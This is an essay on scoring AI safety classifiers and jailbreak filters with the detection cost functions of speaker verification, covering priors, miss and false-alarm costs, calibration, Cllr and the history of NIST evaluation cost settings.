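# Scoring AI safety classifiers with the detection cost functions of speaker verification

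## What is being detected, and how detectors are usually scored

Speaker verification automatically checks whether a particular person is speaking in a recording. It is used in telephone banking, forensics and surveillance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run public evaluations of it since 1996, and the main score in these evaluations is an expected cost. Before anyone sees a result, the organisers specify how common the target speaker is and the costs of missing that speaker and of accepting someone else.

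AI companies now run another kind of detector, which screens users' requests to a language model and the model's answers. Researchers mostly score these detectors without stating how much each kind of error matters. The speech community's method might work better, but the comparison only makes sense if both kinds of detector do the same kind of job, which they largely do.

### One kind of task

A speaker verification test consists of trials. In each trial under NIST's plan for its 2024 evaluation (NIST, 2024), the system receives a sample of the target person's speech and a second recording, and has to determine whether the target is present in the second. The system outputs a score, a number that rises as the evidence for the target gets stronger. The decision is yes if the score is above a threshold and no if it is below. *Analysis of the NIST 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Singer,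 Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2024 evaluation as the latest in the series.

A spoofing detector judges whether a voice is real. A few seconds of a victim's speech are now enough to clone a voice, and according to *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), human listeners can no longer tell the best fakes from genuine recordings. The paper gives the results of the fifth ASVspoof challenge, a public contest in which 53 teams submitted detectors. In the task for stand-alone detectors, each detector scored 138,688 genuine and 542,086 fake utterances. Each recording again gets one score, which is compared with a threshold.

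A safety classifier is a model that scores a request, a response or a whole conversation for harm, so that the operator can block it, flag it or pass it on. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compares 19 of them, from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others. All of these products apply a threshold, even when the customer can't see the score. Microsoft's and Amazon's commercial services do not return an explicit harm score or confidence value, and *TWGuard* (2026) points out that classifiers built on language models generate their verdict as text, with a fixed threshold.

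Some safety classifiers, called jailbreak filters, have the narrower job of stopping deliberate attempts to get forbidden help from an AI model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) is the best-known published design. Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), works in two stages. A detector that uses little compute screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it sent on about 5.5% of all exchanges. Each stage has its own threshold, and both affect what the user experiences.

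Dangerous-capability triggers, rules that impose safeguards or limits once tests suggest that a model has a dangerous ability, fit the detection framework least well. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, collected companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that most describe capability thresholds and compare test results with them. The test results still serve as the score, and the company can still err by leaving a dangerous model without safeguards or by imposing unnecessary ones on a harmless model.

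In practice, test results can be unclear. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high. In such cases it has turned on the safeguards as a precaution. Evaluators also can't count error rates over half a million trials, because each new model is a single case.

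### Two errors, and a quarrel over names

A detector can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. The usual layout for the four outcomes is a confusion matrix:

| | The case belongs to the class | The case does not belong |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | true positive | false alarm (false positive) |
| Detector does not flag it | miss (false negative) | true negative |

The miss rate is the share of cases inside the class that the detector fails to flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases outside the class that it flags. Recall is one minus the miss rate, so a detector that misses 10% of the cases inside the class has a recall of 90%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct.

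Raising the threshold produces more misses and fewer false alarms. A detector's operating point is its miss rate and false alarm rate at a given threshold.

The prior is the assumed share of cases that belong to the class, and it need not match the share in the test set. For their mid-2000s evaluations, Przybocki, Martin and Le (*NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation Chronicles*) set the prior of a target trial at 0.01 to reflect the applications they had in mind. They note that this figure does not match the make-up of the test data. Setting the prior separately is useful because test designers like to include many cases of both classes, while one class is often rare in practice.

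The choice of which class to treat as the one being detected is a convention, and neighbouring fields have made opposite choices. In speaker recognition, the class to detect is the wanted speaker, who is rare. The 2024 evaluation uses two assumed rates, one target in 100 trials and one in 200. Spoofing detection for speech began as an add-on to speaker verification and still uses a high score to mean "accept". *t-DCF* (Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats genuine human speech as the positive class, so a "miss" is a genuine person whom the system rejects and a "false alarm" is a fake that it accepts.

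ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for testing such defences in biometrics generally, reverses these terms. It defines a false positive as a legitimate user whom the system mistakes for an attacker, and a false negative as an attack that the system accepts.

Wang and colleagues weight the miss rate nearly twice as heavily as the false-alarm rate. A miss here is a rejected genuine speaker, so the weighting counts rejected genuine speakers more heavily than undetected attacks. A reader who comes from AI safety would assume the opposite, taking a miss to be an undetected attack.

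Biometrics researchers avoid this problem by naming the misclassified class in each error rate. *Diff-IrisPAD* (2026), on fake irises, reports an "attack presentation classification error rate" and a "bona fide presentation classification error rate". Work on safety classifiers usually treats harm as the class to be detected. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), for example, explicitly defines risk as the positive class.

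| Setting | Class to be detected | A miss | A false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker verification | The wanted speaker | The system overlooks the wanted speaker | The system takes someone else for the wanted speaker |
| Spoofing detection in the ASVspoof papers | Genuine speech | The system rejects a genuine recording | The system accepts a fake |
| ISO/IEC standard for biometric attacks | The attack | The system accepts an attack | The system flags a legitimate user |
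| Safety classifiers and jailbreak filters | Harm | The classifier lets harm through | The classifier stops a benign request |
| Dangerous-capability triggers | A model with the dangerous ability | The model goes without safeguards | Safeguards burden a model that lacks the ability |

### The usual scores

Ranking detectors by two error rates is awkward, so people look for one number. The most popular is accuracy, the share of decisions that are right. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) reviewed papers from three 2024 conferences with the help of a language model. Accuracy was the most common metric at two of them, a general machine-learning conference and one on fairness, where more than half the papers used it. AUROC came second there and first at the third, a health conference.

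AUROC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen case from the class being detected scores higher than a randomly chosen case from outside it, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are equal. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives, the false alarms and the misses, so it doesn't depend on the number of true negatives.

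F1 is close to a standard metric for safety classifiers. *Poly-Guard* reports it alongside recall and the false-alarm rate. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that also covers models' reasoning, reports both error rates but calls F1 a "reliable indicator of safety judgment correctness". *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) computes F1 at a threshold of 0.5, chosen because it is standard, and adds the area under the precision-recall curve, which is related to AUROC and averages precision over all levels of recall.

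Each of these numbers omits something an operator needs. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a deployed filter runs at one. The EER is measured at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, which is chosen using the correct answers and is seldom the threshold an operator wants. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) calls both metrics inappropriate when the system's output is a decision, and recommends expected cost for all classification tasks. Speech researchers had reached a similar view. NIST's evaluators wanted operating points with far fewer false alarms than misses, and Wang and colleagues dropped the EER as their main score because a real system must fix its threshold in advance and because the two errors are not equally important. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) describes expected cost as widely adopted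 for speaker verification and language recognition.

The choice of score matters little when one detector is clearly better. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested two open classifiers on medical queries, Meta's Llama-Guard-3-1B and Google's ShieldGemma-2B. Both blocked more than 98% of the harmful queries, but Llama-Guard also blocked 6.4% of the benign clinical questions, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma would do better under nearly any sensible score. The choice matters more when one detector misses fewer harmful queries and the other raises fewer false alarms, or when someone must set a threshold for a single detector.

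### When harm is rare

The prior does most of the damage to intuition, and Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, have a clean example. Imagine 100,000 calls or messages, of which 0.1% are attempts at fraud by deepfake. A defence stops 90% of the attacks and interferes with only 0.1% of the legitimate interactions. Those sound like excellent figures. The counts are:

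| | Attacks | Benign interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Defence intervenes | 90 | about 100 |
| Defence does not intervene | 10 | about 99,800 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |

Precision is 90 out of 190, or 47.4%. More than half of the people the defence interrupts have done nothing wrong, because innocent people outnumber attackers 999 to 1.

Accuracy is useless here because the defence gets 99.89% of cases right, and switching it off would get 99.90% right. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* gives a similar warning for AI agents. When most records are harmless, a predictor can have high accuracy and still miss much of the risk.

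Ho and colleagues then vary the assumptions, always with 90% of attacks stopped. The F1 column below follows from their counts.

| Share of attacks | Benign interactions stopped | Attacks stopped | Benign stops | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% | 62% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47.4% | 62% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 2% |

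The rows with a 1% false-alarm rate all describe the same defence. Its precision falls from about 50% to under 1% as attacks get rarer, but its AUROC does not change.

F1 does change noticeably, but only if the test set has the same proportion of attacks as real use. On a benchmark with 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign cases, the defence that stops 1% of benign interactions gets an F1 of 94.2%, and the one that stops 0.1% gets 94.7%. These scores look nearly tied, but in service, at one attack per thousand interactions, the first defence would produce ten times as many false alarms as the second.

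Benchmark designers often choose benign cases that look suspicious, so a false-alarm rate from a benchmark may be higher than the rate on ordinary traffic. Ho and colleagues want this rate estimated from, or adjusted to, the traffic the system will receive. *Constitutional Classifiers* took a similar approach, measuring refusals on 5,000 conversations sampled at random from Anthropic's chat service.

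The prior is the harder number to set. Ho and colleagues recommend reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates, since these are rarely known precisely. For spoofing, Kinnunen and colleagues argue that an evaluator can only assert a reasonable value, because if anyone could detect and count the attacks, there would be little need for research on detecting them.

Whether 47% precision is good depends on more than the prior. Ho and colleagues say it depends on the burden an intervention imposes and the harm it prevents, so more false alarms can be justified for a callback before a large transfer than for blocking routine calls. Suppose lowering the threshold let the defence stop 95 of the 100 attacks instead of 90, but raised the number of benign stops from 100 to 999. Each extra attack stopped would then mean about 180 extra benign stops. That is far too many to stop a nuisance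 caller, but may be well worth accepting to stop someone seeking help with a weapon that could kill thousands.

AUROC cannot distinguish the two settings, because the detector is the same at both. F1 would drop from 62% to 16%, which counts strongly against the change regardless of the attack. The F1 formula itself sets how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm. Near any given operating point, one more miss lowers F1 about as much as 2/F1 − 1 more false alarms, which is 2.2 at the original setting in this example and 1.1 on the balanced benchmark. No one chose these weights with a particular harm in mind, and they change with the detector's performance and the make-up of the test set.

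In Kinnunen and colleagues' framework, the evaluator chooses the costs before obtaining any scores and states them as numbers that others can dispute. For a filter in front of an AI model, who decides how many refusals of benign requests are as bad as one missed harm, and can anyone tell from the metric what number they chose?

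## The detection cost function and the decision theory behind it

An operator has to choose between two filters for the same AI model, and one request in a thousand is harmful. Filter A misses 5% of the harmful requests and stops 1% of the benign ones. Filter B misses 20% and stops only 0.05%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and benign requests, A gets an F1 of 0.97 and B gets 0.89, so by the usual standard A is clearly better. Out of 100,000 real requests, the errors would be:

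| | Harmful requests missed (of 100) | Benign requests stopped (of 99,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 5 | 999 |
| Filter B | 20 | 50 |

Switching from A to B lets through 15 more harmful requests and refuses 949 fewer benign ones, or about 63 fewer needless refusals for each additional harmful request let through. An operator should choose A if they think one missed harmful request is worse than 63 needless refusals, and B if they think it is less bad. The detection cost function (DCF) generalizes this comparison to any detector.

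### From two error rates to one cost

Call the prior π, the cost of a miss C_miss and the cost of a false alarm C_fa, and let correct decisions cost nothing. A request picked at random is harmful with probability π, and the filter then misses it with probability P_miss. It is benign with probability 1 − π, and the filter then stops it with probability P_fa. The average cost per request is therefore

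DCF = C_miss × π × P_miss + C_fa × (1 − π) × P_fa

The two error rates come from the test set, and the other three numbers come from whoever plans to use the detector.

If a needless refusal costs 1 unit and a miss costs 100, filter A costs 0.0150 units per request and B costs 0.0205. These figures are hard to interpret, since doubling both costs would double them. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* recommends dividing by the cost of the best policy that ignores the input. Never flagging anything costs C_miss × π, which is 0.1 here. Flagging everything costs C_fa × (1 − π), which is 0.999. Never flagging is cheaper, and dividing the DCF by its cost gives

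normalised cost = P_miss + β × P_fa, where β = (C_fa / C_miss) × (1 − π) / π

| Cost ratio (C_miss / C_fa) | β | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9 | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| 63 | 15.9 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 9.99 | 0.150 | 0.205 |

A value of 1 means that the filter is no better than having no filter. At a cost ratio of 10, A is slightly worse than that. It stops 95 harmful requests, which are worth 950 refusals at this ratio, but it causes 999 refusals.

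Above a ratio of 999, β falls below 1, blocking everything becomes the better blind policy, and the normalised cost becomes P_miss / β + P_fa. Filter B does worse than blocking everything once the ratio passes about 5,000, and filter A does worse once it passes about 19,800. If a harm is severe enough to put the ratio above the second figure, neither filter is accurate enough to justify leaving the service open.

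The prior and the two costs affect the normalised cost only through β. A prior of 0.1% with a cost ratio of 100 gives a β of about 10, and so does a prior of 9.1% with equal costs. *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (Rohdin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this to simplify its calculations by folding the costs into the priors and then treating all errors as equally bad. Two people who disagree about how common harm is and how bad it is can also still agree on which filter to buy, if their estimates give the same β. They would still disagree about how much harm gets through in total, because that depends on the prior itself.

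The formula gives every miss the same cost, although missing a recipe for a nerve agent can do far more harm than missing an insult. Using the average cost of a miss is fine if the filter misses mild and severe harms at the same rate. If it misses severe harms at a higher rate, the DCF comes out too low. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) proposes a weighted accuracy that is equivalent to minimising total cost when costs do not vary from case to case, and separately tests what happens when costs do vary. For a safety classifier, the simplest remedy is probably to compute a separate DCF for each category of harm.

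The same method covers systems with more than two actions. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* gives the example of a doctor who reads a scan and can operate, send the patient home or order more tests. Each combination of action and true condition gets its own cost, and the score is the average cost over all cases. A filter that can block a request, let it through or pass it to a human reviewer would need six costs, one for each action on a harmful request and one for each action on a harmless request.

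### Where to put the threshold

Costs also determine which requests a filter should stop. Suppose the filter outputs a probability p that a request is harmful. Letting the request through has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fa. Stopping it therefore has the lower expected cost whenever p is above C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss). If C_miss is 100 times C_fa, this cut-off is 1/101, or about 1%.

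An operator who believes a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore stop requests that are almost 99% likely to be innocent. An operator who finds that absurd probably doesn't believe the ratio. Any stated cost can be checked this way.

A classifier's probabilities depend on the prior in its training data. If half of that data is harmful, the probabilities will be far too high for ordinary traffic, where harmful requests are much rarer. Speech researchers avoid this problem by using the likelihood ratio (LR), which is the probability of the evidence if the case belongs to the class, divided by its probability if it does not. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a request is harmful are the LR times the prior odds, π / (1 − π). Substituting this into the rule above and rearranging gives a test that stops the request if the LR is greater than β, or equivalently if the log-likelihood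 ratio is greater than ln β.

This cut-off, ln β, is the Bayes threshold. For the two filters it is 2.3 at a cost ratio of 100 and 4.6 at a ratio of 10. The operator can change it at any time without retraining or retesting.

In *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?*, Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart (2021) use this rule to divide the work between the maker of the detector, who supplies log-likelihood ratios, and the user, who supplies the prior and the costs. They argue that no detector can learn the prior from its inputs or its training data, because the prior depends entirely on the application. They therefore don't treat a user's wrong choice of prior as a fault in the detector.

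### When the threshold is wrong

Filter A's cost might be 1.05 at a ratio of 10 because its scores separate harmful from benign requests badly, or because its threshold is in the wrong place. The threshold must be at least part of the problem, since raising it until A flags nothing would lower the cost to 1.

Speaker verification evaluations report two costs to separate poor discrimination from poor calibration. The minimum cost, minDCF, is the lowest cost that any threshold gives on the test set, found with the answers known. The actual cost, actDCF, is the cost at a threshold fixed beforehand, normally ln β. The difference between them is the calibration loss, the part of the actual cost that arises because the scores are not accurate log-likelihood ratios.

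The error rates of A and B at one threshold don't determine their minDCF, so the example needs an assumption. Suppose each filter's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for harmful and one for benign requests. The two error rates then fix how far apart the curves are, and the rest follows:

| | Actual cost, ratio 10 | Minimum cost, ratio 10 | Actual cost, ratio 100 | Minimum cost, ratio 100 |
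|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 1.05 | 0.29 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Filter B | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.205 | 0.109 |

On this assumption, B is the better detector at both ratios. A wins at a ratio of 100 only because its threshold is closer to the best one for that ratio. A's threshold would be ideal for a ratio of about 260, and B's for a ratio of about 6. For an operator with a cost ratio of 100, B is therefore the better choice if the supplier lets customers move the threshold, and A is the better choice if not.

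Developers can also use the split to decide what to work on. Calibration loss is easy to remove, usually by stretching and shifting the scores with two numbers fitted on separate data. A high minDCF means that the classifier itself needs to improve. Gaps in real systems can be as large as A's. One of Rohdin and colleagues' entries, which averaged the rescaled scores of three models, had a minDCF of 0.26 and an actDCF of 1.00. Its scores contained plenty of information, but at the prescribed threshold it did no better than a blind policy.

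The minDCF is somewhat optimistic, because the evaluator picks the threshold using the test set's labels. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* accepts this where the test set is large and the adjustment is simple, as in speaker verification, and otherwise recommends fitting the adjustment on separate data. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee a useful classifier. If 0.1% of requests were harmful, a filter that gave every request a 0.1% chance of being harmful would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Ferrer and Ramos, in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, therefore argue that calibration metrics are useful for diagnosis during development but not for judging how good a system is.

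Both minDCF and actDCF describe one value of β. Cllr, the cost of the log-likelihood ratio, covers all of them:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log2(1 + 1/LR) over harmful cases + average of log2(1 + LR) over benign cases]

A detector that always reports a likelihood ratio of 1, and so provides no information, gets a Cllr of 1. A harmful request with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 gets a penalty near zero, while one with a likelihood ratio of one in a million gets a penalty of about 20, because the detector was very confident and wrong. The penalty has no upper limit, so a few such errors can ruin an otherwise good score.

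Cllr is a version of the log loss used to train most classifiers, with the two classes weighted equally. It also equals a weighted sum of expected costs over every possible operating point, each at its Bayes threshold, so poor separation and poor calibration both raise it. Under the bell-curve assumption, and with perfectly calibrated scores, A would have a Cllr of 0.090 and B 0.075.

### The cost ratios hidden in common metrics

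Other common metrics, like F1, give each error a hidden weight. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, by the speech researcher Luciana Ferrer, works out these weights. She has since argued in a journal paper, *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes* (2025), that expected cost is better than the alternatives. The table applies her results to the two filters, with false alarms counted in real traffic.

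| Metric | False alarms that count as much as one miss | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, real traffic | 1 | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 999 | 97.0% | 90.0% |
| F1, balanced test set | about 1,060 for A, 1,250 for B | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| F1, real traffic | about 12 for A, 2 for B | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Net benefit at a stated ratio of 100, per 100,000 requests | 100 | 85.0 | 79.5 |

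Accuracy is one minus the expected cost when both errors cost 1. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so it sets each error's cost in inverse proportion to how common its class is. When one request in a thousand is harmful, a miss counts 999 times as much as a false alarm. A researcher may choose balanced accuracy only to stop the larger class from dominating the score, and unintentionally make a strong assumption about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

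F1 belongs to the F-beta family, whose beta is unrelated to the β in this section. The numerator of 1 − F-beta is an expected cost in which one miss counts as much as beta² false alarms. The denominator, however, grows with the number of cases the detector flags, so if two detectors have the same expected cost, the one that flags more cases gets the better F-beta.

In Ferrer's examples, three detectors each make 90 errors on 1,000 cases, 100 of which belong to the target class. The detector that makes only false alarms gets an F1 of 0.69, the one that makes 45 errors of each kind gets 0.55, and the one that makes only misses gets 0.18. Someone who wants to penalise misses more heavily can give them a higher cost, and readers can see that number.

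The two F1 rows in the table rank the filters differently because F1 depends on the mix of harmful and harmless examples in the test set. On the balanced benchmark, a single false alarm corresponds to 999 in real traffic, so choosing a filter by its benchmark F1 means counting a miss as worse than 1,000 needless refusals. That may be right for some harms, but it would be odd for mild profanity.

Net benefit, a metric from medicine, is the only one in the table that requires its user to state the cost ratio. It divides the number of false alarms by that ratio and subtracts the result from the number of true positives. At a ratio of 10 it falls to −4.9 for A and 75.0 for B. Ferrer prefers the normalised cost because a value of 1 marks a useless system, which is not true of net benefit. The objection seems minor where harm is rare, because a system that never flags anything has a net benefit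 of zero, which is as easy to remember as 1.

Metrics with stated costs are rare in machine learning. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* surveyed 2,610 papers and found that accuracy and AUROC dominated. Scores such as log loss, which average over many cost ratios, appeared in fewer than 15% of papers, and in fewer than 5% at the general machine-learning conference. The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers checked only a handful of the papers by hand.

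### When nobody knows the costs

There is a serious case for leaving costs out. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, point out that people seldom know costs and priors precisely, and that both keep changing. The amount of fraud, for example, changes from month to month. A classifier that is best under one set of assumptions may be poor under another. Costs also differ between users. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* notes that missing a speaker may cost much more in a search through recordings than in access to a bank account, and the same verifier may serve both.

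Provost and Fawcett's solution is to work out which classifiers could be best under any assumptions. They plot each one as a point, with its false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and its recall on the vertical axis, and add two corners for never flagging and always flagging. Then they draw the convex hull, the tightest boundary around the points that never bends inwards. Points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line whose slope is β, so only a classifier on the upper edge of the hull can be the cheapest. For the two filters, with their thresholds fixed, the edge gives:

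| Cost ratio | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | No filter |
| 0.6 to 63 | Filter B |
| 63 to about 19,800 | Filter A |
| Above about 19,800 | Block everything |

A third filter that missed 15% of harmful requests and stopped 0.6% of benign ones would fall below the edge, so at every cost ratio one of the other choices would have a lower cost. The operator could discard it without knowing the costs.

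Cost curves show the same information by plotting each detector's expected cost against the prior or the cost ratio. Both methods let researchers put off choosing costs until someone needs to use the detector. Neither gives a single number for a leaderboard, and researchers who want one usually use AUROC.

Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, give the best defence of AUROC. They compare a naive Bayes model, which has the better AUROC (0.79 against 0.67), with a decision tree, which has the better Brier score (0.24 against 0.33). The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. How the user sets the threshold determines which model has the lower expected loss, averaged over a wide range of cost ratios. If the user treats the scores as probabilities, the tree has the lower loss (0.23 against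 0.33). If the user instead decides what share of cases to flag, naive Bayes has the lower loss (0.19 against 0.25). AUROC therefore measures the expected loss of a user who relies on the ranking and ignores the scores themselves.

Some safety teams can review only a fixed number of conversations. If reviewers can read 500 a day, they need the 500 most suspicious ones, whatever their exact scores. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* likewise recommends AUROC for allocating a limited resource, such as intensive-care beds, when its size is not known in advance. But a filter that blocks requests has no quota and can judge each request separately. If AUROC is read as an average cost in that setting, the model's own scores determine how much weight each cost ratio gets, as the statistician David Hand showed in 2009. Those scores don't measure how bad it is to miss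 a harmful request.

Brümmer and colleagues prove that the overall error rate of a perfectly calibrated detector cannot exceed its EER, whatever the prior. This is a better defence of the EER than the usual one, but the bound is too loose to be useful here. Under the bell-curve assumption, both filters have an EER of about 2%. An operator who never flagged anything would have an error rate equal to the prior, which is only 0.1%, and a calibrated detector's error rate cannot exceed that either.

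Another popular way to avoid stating costs is to fix the false-alarm rate, say at 1%, and compare recall. Both filters meet that limit and A has the higher recall, so A ranks first even for an operator with a cost ratio of 10, who would be better off with no filter. Brümmer and colleagues call the method a crude way of taking the prior and the costs into account, and say that a bad choice of rate does as much damage as a bad choice of cost. The threshold is also guaranteed to give the chosen rate exactly only on the data used to set it. For applications that must reach a certain recall, *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* suggests finding the β at which a baseline system reaches that recall and scoring every system by cost at that β.

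Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score and log loss, are a stronger alternative. Under these rules, a forecaster does best by reporting honest probabilities. Each rule averages expected cost over many cost ratios. *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty* extends this idea by deriving a loss from a probability distribution over the unknown costs. Several familiar losses are special cases of this approach.

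The Brier score weights cost ratios in a way that poorly suits rare and serious harms. Let c be the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss. The Brier score gives equal weight to every c from 0 to 1, so half of its weight goes to cases where stopping a benign request is worse than missing a harmful one. Only about 8% goes to cases where a miss is 10 to 100 times worse than a false alarm. Medical statisticians made a similar complaint in 2017 about thresholds that no doctor would use. Log loss spreads its weight evenly over the logarithm of the cost ratio, which suits rare and serious harms better but still includes ratios that nobody holds.

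*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* addresses this by averaging only over the range of thresholds that experts find plausible. Its example is tamoxifen, a drug that doctors can give to women at high risk of breast cancer. Guidelines disagree on how high the risk must be, with thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, which correspond to cost ratios of roughly 59 and 32. Averaged over all thresholds, a model tuned for a 2% cut-off had the worst Brier score of the four compared, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Within the disputed range it was the best, and it remained so when the ends of the range were moderately changed, so doctors could choose a model without agreeing on a threshold.

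The two filters are a harder case for averaging because their ranking changes at a ratio of 63. Averaged evenly on a logarithmic scale over ratios from 10 to 100, the normalised cost is 0.44 for A and 0.22 for B. Over ratios from 30 to 300, it is 0.18 for A and 0.21 for B. Both ranges sound reasonable, so an evaluator could pick the winner by picking the range. Reporting both full curves and the ratio at which they cross prevents this.

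Scores that don't require a choice of costs do worse on the same test. Under the bell-curve assumption, A has an AUROC of 0.9975 and B has 0.9983, which correctly identifies B as the better detector for anyone who can move the threshold. But AUROC doesn't show that A, as supplied, is worse than no detector at a cost ratio of 10. Cllr has the same limitation, since it measures the scores and not the threshold that the supplier chose. If a commercial filter returns only a verdict, nobody outside the company can properly calculate AUROC, the Brier score or Cllr. Outsiders can measure only the two error rates, but they can apply a range of costs to them.

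Provost and Fawcett are right that precise costs are rarely available, but operators seldom need them. To choose between A and B, an operator only has to judge whether one missed harm is worse than 63 needless refusals, and many could do that easily. Operators whose cost ratio is close to 63 face the harder question of where costs come from. But an operator with a ratio of 20 should choose a different filter from one with a ratio of 200, so a leaderboard with a single ranking will put the wrong filter first for one of them.

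## Three decades of cost settings in speaker recognition evaluations

NIST ranks every entrant in an evaluation by the same stated costs, although not every user will share them. The first evaluation, in 1996, involved 10 systems and 4,000 trials. *A Brief History of the NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluations* (Greenberg, 2024) counts about 20 evaluations over nearly 30 years and reports that recent ones typically involve hundreds of systems and millions of trials.

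### The settings and the reasons for them

The table lists the main settings, and its last column gives the normalised cost of one hypothetical detector in each evaluation. The detector's scores follow the bell curves of the earlier example, its EER is 5%, and its threshold is always at ln β. Where NIST used two priors, it averaged the two costs.

| Evaluation | Miss cost | False-alarm cost | Prior | β | Cost of the imaginary detector |
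|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.27 |
| 2010, core test | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 999 | 0.77 |
| 2012 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 and 0.001 | 99 and 999 | 0.64 |
| 2016 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 and 0.005 | 99 and 199 | 0.56 |
| 2018, telephone speech | 1 | 1 | 0.01 and 0.005 | 99 and 199 | 0.56 |
| 2018, sound from videos | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.33 |
| 2020, telephone challenge | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.33 |
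| 2021 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 and 0.05 | 99 and 19 | 0.43 |
| 2024 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 and 0.005 | 99 and 199 | 0.56 |

The detector is the same in every row, but its cost nearly triples between the first row and the second.

The first row's values appear in NIST's *1999 Speaker Recognition Evaluation Evaluation Plan* (1999), which names no application for them. NIST's evaluators later wrote that the prior reflected the uses they had in mind. NIST (2010) set both costs to 1 and cut the prior to one in 1,000, which raised β a hundredfold. It gave no reason alongside the new values, but it may have wanted to push research towards the very low false-alarm rates needed to search a large archive for one voice. The values aren't enough to confirm this, because a miss cost of 10 with one target in 10,000 trials would have given almost the same β.

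NIST (2012) averaged the 2010 cost with a second cost at a prior of 0.01, explaining that this would make the measure more stable and make good calibration matter over a wider range of scores.

NIST gave no reasons for the later changes in its scoring rules. NIST (2016) replaced the prior of 0.001 with 0.005. NIST (2018) kept the resulting pair for telephone speech and used 0.05 for sound from online videos. The kind of recording does not seem to explain the difference, since NIST (2020) used 0.05 for telephone speech too. NIST (2021) used 0.01 and 0.05 for voices, faces and the two combined. *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) lists "updated cost function parameters" among the evaluation's new features, but the updated values are the ones from 2016.

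### Why the scoring prior is not the share of targets in the test

In the 1999 test, each recording came with 11 possible speakers, at most one of whom was correct. Targets therefore made up no more than 9% of trials, but NIST scored the systems as if targets made up 1%. In 2010, NIST warned in a footnote that the scoring prior is "definitely not the same" as the share of targets in the test data, and repeated the point in 2012.

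Setting the prior separately from the test's own share of targets has a large effect on the score. With the 1999 costs and a prior of 1%, a system that misses 10% of targets and accepts 1% of impostors has a normalised cost of 0.20, and false alarms account for half of it. If NIST had used the test's share of targets, one in 11, as the prior, β would have been 1 and the cost 0.11, with false alarms accounting for about a tenth. A benchmark designer who added target trials to measure misses better would then also have changed how much false alarms matter.

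NIST can choose any prior because it measures each error rate within its own class, so the mix of classes doesn't affect either rate. But changing the prior adjusts only for how common impostors are, not for what they are like. In NIST's tests the impostor is always of the same sex as the target, which makes the trials harder than comparisons with random callers. The measured false-alarm rate is therefore probably higher than it would be in many real uses, whatever the prior. Safety benchmarks that use suspicious-looking benign requests have the same problem.

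### From decisions to likelihood ratios

Up to 2010, NIST required participants to submit a yes-or-no decision as well as a score for each trial. It explained in both 1999 and 2010 that choosing a threshold is a necessary part of any speaker detection system and a hard research problem. If teams had submitted only scores on their own scales, NIST could have calculated the minimum cost but not the cost of the decisions a user would get.

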